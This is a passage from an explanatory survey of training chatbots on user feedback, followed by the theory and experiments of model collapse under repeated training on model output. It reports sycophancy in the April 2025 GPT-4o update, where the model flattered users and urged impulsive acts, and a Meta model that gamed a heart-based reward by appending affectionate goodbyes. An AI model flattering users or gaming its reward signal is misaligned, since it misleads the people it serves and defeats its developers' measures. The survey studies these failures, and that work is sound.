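OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

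The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but the company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

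In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy an answer and regret it later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of the user discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or similar behavior, but one user blamed the flattery for a false belief that their project would succeed.

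OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. An experiment at Meta provides better evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies users of Meta's assistant would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward. All three versions were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety.

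In a live test with at least a million messages per version, users gave 9.7% more hearts to a version trained with a low weight on hearts than to one trained with no weight on them, and 28% more to a version with a higher weight. The replies became more positive and "bubbly". Both weighted versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, and filtering its training data barely helped.

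Users had put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a friendly conversation. When the researchers trained the model too strongly to earn hearts, it learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The users who left hearts were probably sincere and friendly, but the model learned to produce the goodbyes that often came just before a heart.

Meta relied more on trained raters for another product, in which people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe users' reactions as noisy even after extensive filtering. They based the main reward on the trained raters' judgments and used two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the person kept chatting, to help select training examples. Seven of eight new versions increased how much people used the characters. Usage is a commercial measure,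 and a manipulative character could also increase it.

### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down alone cannot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user was trying again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

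Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these conversations for preference training in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback, and the researchers marked the rewrite as better than the original. In the second, a model summarised each user's preferences from past conversations. It then wrote 64 answers to a request, and a scoring model picked the best and worst for that user.

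Ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama model. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with the scoring model 74.0% of the time. When another model judged how well the answers suited real users, training on rewrites raised the score by 23.4 points after poor feedback and poor rewrites were removed, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering.

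Training on conversations with 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This is a reason for caution about training a model on a small group of admirable people, although the test measured how well answers suited a wide range of users, not whether the answers were ethical.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from the next message without writing a new answer. It works as follows:

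1. Take a conversation up to one of the model's answers, along with the user's next message.
2. Show the model the conversation again, this time with the next message included as a hint.
3. Go through the original answer token by token, and calculate how likely the model was to write each token with the hint and without it.
4. Train the model to make tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

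For each token, the training signal is

*A* = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

where *p*₁ is its probability with the hint and *p*₀ its probability without. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for one word. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.1, then *A* is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "Yes". If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would have barely moved and the model would have learned almost nothing.

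The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. These conversations yielded about 50,000 pairs, each made up of an answer and the message that followed it. The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores; higher is better.

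| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard prompts, mostly mathematics and code (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

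The gains were modest but useful, given that nobody labelled the answers for this training. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on general requests but got slightly worse at mathematics and code. Training it only to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers lowered its score on general requests to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' reactions.

Precise feedback seems to help most. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used a related method on mathematics problems, with a model as the critic. They found that the model being trained learned more from comments on each step of an answer than from a correct solution. A considerate user who explains exactly where an answer went wrong may therefore be more useful than one who supplies a better answer.

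Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using other models to play the users. One simulated user wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the trained model's summaries suited this user better than the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 the figure was above 95%. In another test, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style too. In a third test, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones.

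A model that adapts this quickly could also learn to flatter. If a user replies "Stop contradicting me", the hint would probably make the words that corrected the user less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains a model towards whatever the user wants. They warn that it cannot by itself distinguish good influences from hostile ones. The benchmarks in the table would not reveal this problem, because they measure skill and usefulness rather than honesty or concern for the user.

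### Approval and ethics

These records are better evidence about how people use chatbots than about how to make a chatbot good. They come from real conversations, including rude and manipulative ones that a laboratory study might miss. But users who leave a heart or complain about an answer may not be typical, and nobody checked whether following their wishes was good for them or anyone else.

The largest improvements also depended on someone or something other than the user to judge which feedback to trust. Crowdworkers' judgements helped sort BlenderBot's replies, and a scoring model filtered the feedback Jin and colleagues used. Choosing kinder users would reduce the need to filter out abuse, but flattery would still have to be filtered out, since a kind person may thank a chatbot out of politeness or, as in the warmth study, prefer comfort to accuracy.

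Kind people might contribute more through their objections. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they were right to stop speaking to their sister, and the person replies, "You never asked what she said." Training on that reply could make the model slower to take sides. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets a user's reaction. A principle against flattery might then keep the model from learning to agree when it trains on a reply like "Stop contradicting me", but they have not tested this.

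## The mathematics of repeated training on model output

The improved version of BlenderBot learned partly from messages that the previous version had written. If a developer repeats this over many versions, small errors can build up. Mathematicians have worked out how this happens in models far simpler than a chatbot. These models leave out a great deal, but they show why variety disappears and how much a little human text or a good judge can help.

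### What counts as collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, so later models misjudge the original data. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, such as uncommon words or unusual opinions. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

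They trace the process to three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling, because a limited amount of text will miss some of what a model could have written. The second is the limits of the model itself. For example, a model that can represent only one peak will misdescribe data with two peaks, no matter how much data it has. The third is imperfect training, which can leave errors even when the model has unlimited data and could represent it perfectly.

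Other researchers define collapse differently. Some say a loop has collapsed only if its error keeps growing without limit, while others say it has collapsed if adding more data stops helping. *Position* (2025) points out that researchers can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether collapse occurred.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose that one in every 1,000 words a model writes is "thimble". Someone collects 1,000 words of its output and trains a new model on them. The chance that "thimble" is missing from the sample is

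0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the new model copies the word frequencies in its training text, it will give any word missing from that text a probability of zero and never write it. In a replacement loop, each model trains only on the previous model's output, so a lost word cannot return.

A word that survives the first round may disappear in a later one. If every sample has 1,000 words, "thimble" has about an 84% chance of disappearing by the tenth round. Common words last much longer. A bound in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) implies that a word that occurs 100 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

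If the loop runs long enough, only one word will be left. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that each word's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original data. The same reasoning applies to replies. If 70% of the original replies are kind and 30% are curt, 70% of such loops will end with only kind replies and 30% with only curt ones. Sampling error therefore turns a mixture into one extreme or the other at random, without pushing models towards bad values in particular.

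### How a bell curve narrows

Some features of text, such as reply length, vary along a scale. Suppose reply lengths follow a bell curve and each model learns only the curve's mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread). Each model writes *n* replies, and the next model estimates the mean and variance from their lengths.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. The estimated variance is therefore slightly too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. In a replacement loop this shortfall compounds, so after *t* rounds

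expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵗ* × original variance

With 100 replies a round, the expected variance is 99% of the original after one round, 90% after ten and about 37% after 100. These figures are averages over many loops, and a few loops with unusually high variance raise them. In a typical loop, about 13% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds.

Estimating the variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the shortfall. The average variance over many loops then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one loop still shrinks to zero. It shrinks because the errors multiply. For example, a 50% rise in one round followed by a 50% fall in the next leaves the variance at 75% of its starting value.

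The same formula describes how a mix of kind and curt replies loses variety, if we measure variety as the chance that two randomly chosen replies are of different types. With a million replies a round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of this variety. But something that occurs once in a million replies would still have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, so large datasets protect common content much better than rare content.

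Increasing the sample size each round can stop the loss altogether, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how fast it has to grow. When estimates are right on average, it is enough for the sample size to grow slightly faster than the number of rounds. When they have a systematic error that shrinks only slowly as samples grow, the sample size may have to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. Systematic errors require larger samples because they add up from round to round, while random errors partly cancel out.

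Human data can also stop the loss. Suppose that people write 10 of the 100 replies in each round, with the original variance of 1. If *v* is the variance at which the loop settles, then

*v* = 0.99 × (0.9*v* + 0.1)

which gives *v* ≈ 0.91. The loop keeps about 91% of its original variance however long it runs. This calculation ignores the drift of the mean. Including it would raise the figure by about four percentage points, because the human and model replies would have slightly different means, which adds to their combined spread.

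In large samples, including *m* human replies in each round preserves about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the variance, again ignoring drift. The number of human replies therefore matters more than their share. Ten human replies among a million would preserve about 91% of the variance, and one would preserve about half.

### Keeping the earlier data

A developer can keep all the earlier data, including the original human data, and add each round's model output to it. This is called an accumulation loop.

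*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of loop using linear regression, which predicts a number from several measurements by giving each measurement a weight. For example, a model might predict house prices from size, age and location. The first model learns from the real prices of houses. It then predicts prices for the same houses, the researchers add random noise to the predictions, and the next model trains on the result.

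Let *C* be the first model's average squared error in predicting the noise-free price. After *n* rounds the error is

replacement: *C* × *n*

accumulation: *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares these loops with a third, in which each round discards all earlier data but generates a new batch as large as the accumulation loop's dataset.

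| Round | Replacement | Larger batches of model data only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Accumulation works well because the newest batch is a shrinking share of the data. In round 10 it is a tenth of the total, so its noise moves the model's weights a tenth as far as in a replacement loop. Squaring that movement gives an added error of 1/100. The benefit does not come from the amount of data alone, since the third loop has as much data and its error still grows without limit.

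By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is human, all of it from the start. The example is reassuring about the growing amount of model-written text on the web, provided that developers keep the old human text. But the houses in the example are always real, and the model supplies only the prices. A language model may write both the questions and the answers, so errors can enter more of its training text.

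*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression to some other kinds of model. The result can also be adapted to kind and curt replies. If each round adds 100 replies to the pile, the expected variety never falls below 98% of the original. If each round replaces the replies instead, it falls to 37% after 100 rounds.

However, accumulation does not protect every model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood more generally and prove that, under standard assumptions, an accumulation loop can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data approaches zero. They also construct models that break some of these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stays in the training set. These models learn well from ordinary data, so a model can do well in a single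 round and still collapse in a loop.

### When more data stops helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach the much more pessimistic conclusion that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, but they ask whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, rather than whether its error grows from round to round.

In their main case, a model trains once on a mixture in which a fixed share *p* is synthetic. The synthetic data follows a slightly wrong rule, and *c*² measures how wrong it is. With *n* examples and *d* measurements per example, the error is approximately

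σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, because more data drawn from the wrong rule only teaches that rule more precisely.

Suppose that σ² and *c*² are both 1 and *d* is 100. With human data alone, going from 10,000 examples to a million cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0001. With 10% synthetic data, the same increase cuts the error only from 0.02 to about 0.01.

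With 1% synthetic data, the second term is 0.0001, which would double the error at a million examples but barely change it at 10,000. The claim about 1% is therefore correct for unlimited data, but it doesn't mean that a dataset with 1% synthetic text produces a bad model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on mixed data did not necessarily make language models worse.

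This result is compatible with the one for accumulation. After 100 rounds, an accumulation loop has 100 times its original data and about 1.63 times its original error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that the loop has avoided collapse because the error stays below a limit. It has collapsed by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard, because the same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its original value. A developer can conclude from both papers that model output added to human data need not ruin a model, but cannot replace new information about the world.

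The two papers also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that its flaw stays the same size as the dataset grows. In practice, a developer with more human data could train a better teacher model and reduce the flaw.

The theorem's definition of synthetic data is also unusually broad, covering any data that follows a different pattern from the data used to test the model. Letters from 200 kind people could count as synthetic if the model were tested on predicting ordinary web text. If it were tested on writing kind replies, much of the human-written web would count as synthetic, and good replies from a model might be closer to the target. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer human authors, only a reason for caution about training on data that differs from what the developer wants.

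Dohmatob and colleagues examine two remedies:

- **Giving synthetic data less weight.** As the dataset grows, the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero, which amounts to throwing it away.
- **Mixing over several rounds.** Each round trains a new model on human data plus the latest model's output. With enough human data, this restores the normal rate of improvement. In their tests, however, it did worse than training on the human part alone.

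Whether a model collapses also depends on where its synthetic data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from each other. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as its teacher learns only from stable sources. It collapses if its data comes, directly or through other models, from a group with no stable source. A student that learns from one well-grounded teacher is therefore much safer from collapse than the tenth model in a replacement loop.

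### How much human data is enough

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how much human data is needed in repeated training on model output. In one, a single human example each round can be enough, but in the other, the amount needed rises steeply with the number of different outputs a model can produce.

The first result, by Jangjoo and colleagues, appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026. It covers exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and tables of word frequencies. Each round, a model trains on *M* examples from the previous model and *m* from an outside source, such as people. Repeated training by maximum likelihood without outside examples always leads to collapse. One outside example per round can prevent this, even when *M* is enormous. Yasser Roudi, one of the researchers, says in King's College London's *Scientists come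 up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* that "adding just one data point prevents them from generating gibberish".

That makes the result sound more useful than it is. Preventing collapse here means only that the model never gets permanently stuck at an extreme. Jangjoo and colleagues also calculate where the model's parameters, *θ*, will be after a long time. If only outside data prevents collapse, the probability of finding the parameters at *θ* is proportional to

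exp(−2*mD*)

where *D* measures how badly a model with those parameters fits the human data. A statistician who had seen only 2*m* human examples, and knew nothing else, would be about equally uncertain. With one human example a round, the loop therefore remembers about as much about people as two examples could teach it.

Suppose that half of all human replies are kind. With one human reply each round, the formula implies that the long-run share of kind replies is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The model might write almost only kind replies for a while and later almost only curt ones. With ten human replies each round, the share would typically stay within about 11 percentage points of 50%, and with 100, within about 3.5 points.

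The loss of rare content is worse. Suppose people use thousands of words about equally often. If each round of training includes one human-written word, two words picked at random from the model's output would be the same about a third of the time. The loop would not have collapsed in the strict sense, but its output would be too repetitive to be worth reading.

Jangjoo and colleagues also find that a prior can prevent collapse. A prior is an assumption, built into the training method, about which parameter values are plausible. In some models this works without any outside data, but one of their examples, a model of event counts, collapsed despite the prior. Where a prior works, it pulls the model towards the developer's assumptions instead of towards new evidence about people. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters, relative to their data,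 than the theory assumes.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (September 2026) study models that choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as words, in an accumulation loop that receives new human data every round. They want the model to end up close to a stable mixture of human and model data, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding permanent collapse.

They also account for temperature, a setting that changes how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model writes each word as often as its learned probabilities imply. At 0.5, a model that has learned a 60–40 split between two words writes them in a ratio of about 69 to 31. The next model learns this more uneven split, so low temperatures can destroy variety even when the samples are very large. High temperatures push the model towards choosing at random.

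Marchi and colleagues prove that the loop settles near its stable point if the ratio of human to model data is high enough. The required ratio depends heavily on how rare the rarest outcome is. With two equally common outcomes, a temperature of 1 and perfect training, their condition requires more than eight human examples for each model-written one. With 1,000 equally common outcomes, it requires about two million. To keep the error shrinking as the number of outcomes grows, they suggest a ratio that grows slightly faster than that number to the power of 2.5. Having ten times as many outcomes then requires more than 300 times as much human data per model-written example.

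The theorem proves only that the ratio is sufficient, although the paper describes it as a minimum requirement. If the ratio were necessary, it would rule out nearly any use of synthetic text, but its high value comes from the method of proof. In the two examples above, the paper's equation for the loop returns to the human distribution with any constant share of new human data, however small.

A developer can't work out from either result how many human conversations a chatbot needs. Jangjoo and colleagues show that very little new human data can stop a simple loop from getting stuck. Marchi and colleagues show that staying close to human data is a stricter goal, and that rare content makes it harder to prove that a model meets it. A developer who cares about rare content should therefore look for human text that contains it, because adding one ordinary human sentence each round will rarely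 bring back a word like "thimble".

### Choosing what to keep

So far, every reply a model wrote had the same chance of entering the next round's training data. With selection, a person, a program or another model keeps only the replies it judges good.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze the mathematics of training on curated model output in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They start with the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose which to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that others can train on. The users are therefore steering future models, probably without knowing it.

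In the theory, a model produces *K* candidates and a judge picks one, with probability proportional to *eʳ*, where the reward *r* measures how much the judge likes the candidate. The next model trains only on the picks. When *K* is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every possible output by *eʳ* and rescales the probabilities to add to 1.

Suppose a judge favors kind replies over curt ones by two to one. If the judge chooses from many candidates, the odds of a kind reply double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. Selection is weaker when the judge sees only two candidates at a time, because they are often both kind or both curt.

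| Round | Kind replies, many candidates | Chance that two replies are of different types | Kind replies, two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% | 66% |
| 3 | 89% | 20% | 74% |

The third column, which also assumes many candidates, shows the variety lost as the replies improve. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising until only the highest-rated outputs are left. The training is meant to remove curt replies, and outputs that the judge rates equally keep their original proportions. If the judge likes practical advice and quiet sympathy equally, both survive in this idealized model, although with finite samples the rarer one would still gradually disappear.

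Real judges are seldom so neutral, and over many rounds even a preference too weak for the judge to notice can come to dominate the output. Suppose a judge prefers replies with an exclamation mark by 1.1 to 1. After 50 rounds with many candidates, the odds of an exclamation mark have risen by a factor of about 117. If half the replies had one at the start, more than 99% have one at the end.

Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect with small pictures of ten kinds of object. They kept the pictures that a program could classify with confidence, whatever the object. The program's confidence was higher for some objects than others, so the model gradually produced more of those and fewer of the rest. When the researchers mixed real pictures into every round, the proportions stayed roughly even, and average confidence still rose before levelling off.

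The same remedy works in the example with kind replies, where half the replies in the original set are kind. If half of each round's training data comes from that set, the share of kind replies rises to about 64% and stays there. The original data preserves variety, including the curt replies that the judge was meant to remove. A developer who wants variety without curtness could use text written by considerate people as the fixed half.

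Selection also makes a loop vulnerable to bad judges. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to defend against hostile people among those choosing the outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers sincere judges whose tastes change as they get used to the model. For example, someone who reads effusive replies all day may come to find plain ones cold, and so make the next model even more effusive. The paper treats both this drift and the loss of variety as risks, and proposes a way to choose which real data to include, and in what proportion, so that the loop settles where the developer wants.

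A kind person can therefore steer a loop by judging its text, without writing any of it. A person who only wrote replies would have to add 350 kind ones to every 100 existing replies to raise the kind share from 50% to 89%. A judge who prefers kind replies two to one, and has enough candidates to choose from, reaches 89% in three rounds. The judge has to read many replies, but a scoring model trained on the judge's choices can do much of that work.

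The judge cannot select a reply that the model never writes. Ferbach and colleagues' loop ends with the highest-rated outputs that the first model could produce. Suppose a model always reassures people and never gently tells a worried user that they have made a serious mistake. A judge who values that kind of honesty will find no examples to keep. Someone has to write the first examples before selection can make them common.

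## Experiments with repeated training on model output

In the mathematical models, rare content disappears first, and a supply of original data slows or stops the loss. Experiments with language models have mostly had the same results. In these experiments, how quickly the damage occurs also depends heavily on how researchers set up the repeated training, including details unrelated to who wrote the text.

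### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues tested their theory on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this through a ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times.

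They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A model with a perplexity of 34 predicts the text as well as one that gives every correct token a 1 in 34 chance.

OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on real Wikipedia articles. In later generations trained only on model output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. These models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, so repeated training on model output erased only part of what the first model learned.

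In a second version, every round included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This suggests that a little human text helps a lot. However, the first model in this version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the human text was not the only difference between the two versions.

The paper's sample of degraded text shows a more dramatic decline than its averages do. The prompt was about the masons who built English parish church towers. The first model continued with Revival churches, although it placed an 18th-century church in the late 19th century. The next model wrote about St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the model produced a list of languages, and by the ninth it described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

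Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as expected from the theory. They also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues penalized repetition to check whether repeated phrases were the cause, but this made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

The method used to generate the text probably contributed to the narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once (five, in this case) and keeps the most probable. Like a low temperature, it favors predictable text over unusual text, so each dataset was probably narrower than the range of text its model could produce.

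### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation loops. They trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, and had the model write a dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on the new stories and all the earlier ones.

The table gives perplexity on the original kind of story, converted from the losses that the paper reports.

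| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

The researchers also ran the third loop from their regression example, which trains only on the latest model's output but uses as much data as the accumulation loop. Perplexity still rose, reaching 8.8 by round 4. Keeping the original data in the training set is therefore the design choice that changes the result. Temperature made a large difference in the replacement loop and almost none in the accumulation loop.

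The models in the accumulation loop improved slightly, but this may have come largely from longer training, since their dataset kept growing, rather than from the model-written stories. In a smaller version of the experiment, which used a fifth of the stories, perplexity fell from 12.9 to 9.8 after three rounds of added model output. Training three times on the original stories, with no model output added, lowered it to 7.3.

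GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. The experiment shows the value of keeping a good original source, whether or not people wrote it.

Accumulation also lost some detail. In a similar test with pictures of faces, a replacement loop eventually produced essentially one face. The accumulation loop kept broad differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely vanished from its pictures. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

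Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples of instructions and replies. Performance collapsed when new model output replaced the earlier data, but stayed stable when it was added to that data.

They also tried a compromise for developers who cannot keep training on an ever-growing dataset. All the data stays in the pool, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If the pool grows by 12,500 examples a round and each model trains on 12,500 of them, the tenth model's sample includes about 1,250 of the original examples and the hundredth's about 125. Test error rose more than with full accumulation and less than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

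### Which loop resembles the web

The web is closer to an accumulation loop, since nobody deletes it after training a model. It also keeps gaining new human text, which most accumulation experiments leave out. Kazdan and colleagues consider this mixture of old data, model output and new human data the most realistic scenario, and they think collapse is unlikely under it. The fixed-size sample may be even more realistic for a developer whose computing budget grows more slowly than the web.

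A replacement loop is easier to imagine inside a company, where a developer might have each new chatbot write the whole fine-tuning set for its successor and then discard the old set. The developer could easily avoid this by keeping the old sets, since fine-tuning sets are small.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested when adding model-written replies to the training data helps. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of original and model-written replies. With 1,024 or fewer original replies, adding about 1,024 model-written ones improved the model's predictions. With more original replies, adding model-written ones almost always made its predictions worse. In some cases, removing the model-written replies helped more than doubling the number of original ones did.

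This result gives some support to collecting human conversations. A project with a few hundred good ones can usefully add model-written conversations, but a project with ten thousand may do better without them. However, the test measured how well the model predicted more text like the originals, which favors training on the originals. It did not measure whether the model's replies were wise or kind.

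### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether these loops collapsed depends on the definition. *Position* reviews 28 papers and finds eight in use:

1. Error on real data rises catastrophically, often with no stated threshold.
2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Error keeps growing without limit from round to round.
4. Variety shrinks towards zero.
5. Extra data helps less than it would have without synthetic text.
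6. Distinct kinds of content disappear or blur into each other.
7. Rare content disappears.
8. The model produces content that has no basis in the original data.

In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, in line with the second definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, in line with the third.

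*Position* applies the same analysis to the language experiment in the 2023 preprint version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is not collapse under the third definition, but the strange text in later generations does count as collapse under the eighth.

The paper concludes that models trained on growing sets of mixed data are unlikely to fail catastrophically but will lose some rare content. Three of its four authors had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so its conclusion is not independent of that work. The classification is useful even to someone who rejects the forecast, because researchers who use it have to state what has got worse.

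Researchers still disagree about model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues for judging it by a single training loop rather than the average over many, because a developer trains only one series of models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of model collapse.

The seventh definition probably matters most to someone who wants a considerate chatbot. A model could keep an excellent average score even as rare conversations, such as those about caring for a violent parent with dementia, disappear from its training data.

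### A loss of variety caused by the random numbers

Average perplexity can hide a loss of variety, so some researchers measure variety directly. In *Break Step* (September 2026), Liu and Han did this and found that much of the fastest loss in their experiments came from a software setting.

In each round, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia. A filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They then calculated the share of four-word sequences that were unique across 800 of the texts. A score near 1 means the texts rarely share a phrase.

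A setting called the seed determines the random numbers a language model uses to choose its words. Reusing a seed produces the same numbers, which helps researchers repeat an experiment. Liu and Han compared four ways of setting the seed. The table gives the variety score after three rounds for two models that started at 0.98 or above.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all texts, the same every round | 0.152 | 0.051 |
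| One for all texts, changed every round | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One per text, the same every round | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One per text, changed every round | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The cause is how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, picks each word. It generates a random number for every word in the vocabulary, divides each word's probability by its number, and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.3 and a random number of 1.5, while "General" has a probability of 0.02 and a random number of 0.05. The results are 0.2 and 0.4, so vLLM picks "General".

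This causes no problem in a single text, because over many draws each word wins in proportion to its probability. But if every text uses the same seed, "General" gets the same lucky number at the same position in all of them. It wins wherever it is at all plausible, and the next model learns to give it a higher probability. If that probability rises to 0.1 and the same seed is used again, its result rises to 2, and it wins in even more texts. After three rounds with a repeated shared seed, one phrase had spread to at least 99% of the texts from each of the models that lost variety fastest.

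Correcting the seed later does not fully undo the damage. Liu and Han took the third-round StableLM-2-1.6B model and gave each text its own seed. Variety recovered to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still began with the favored phrase.

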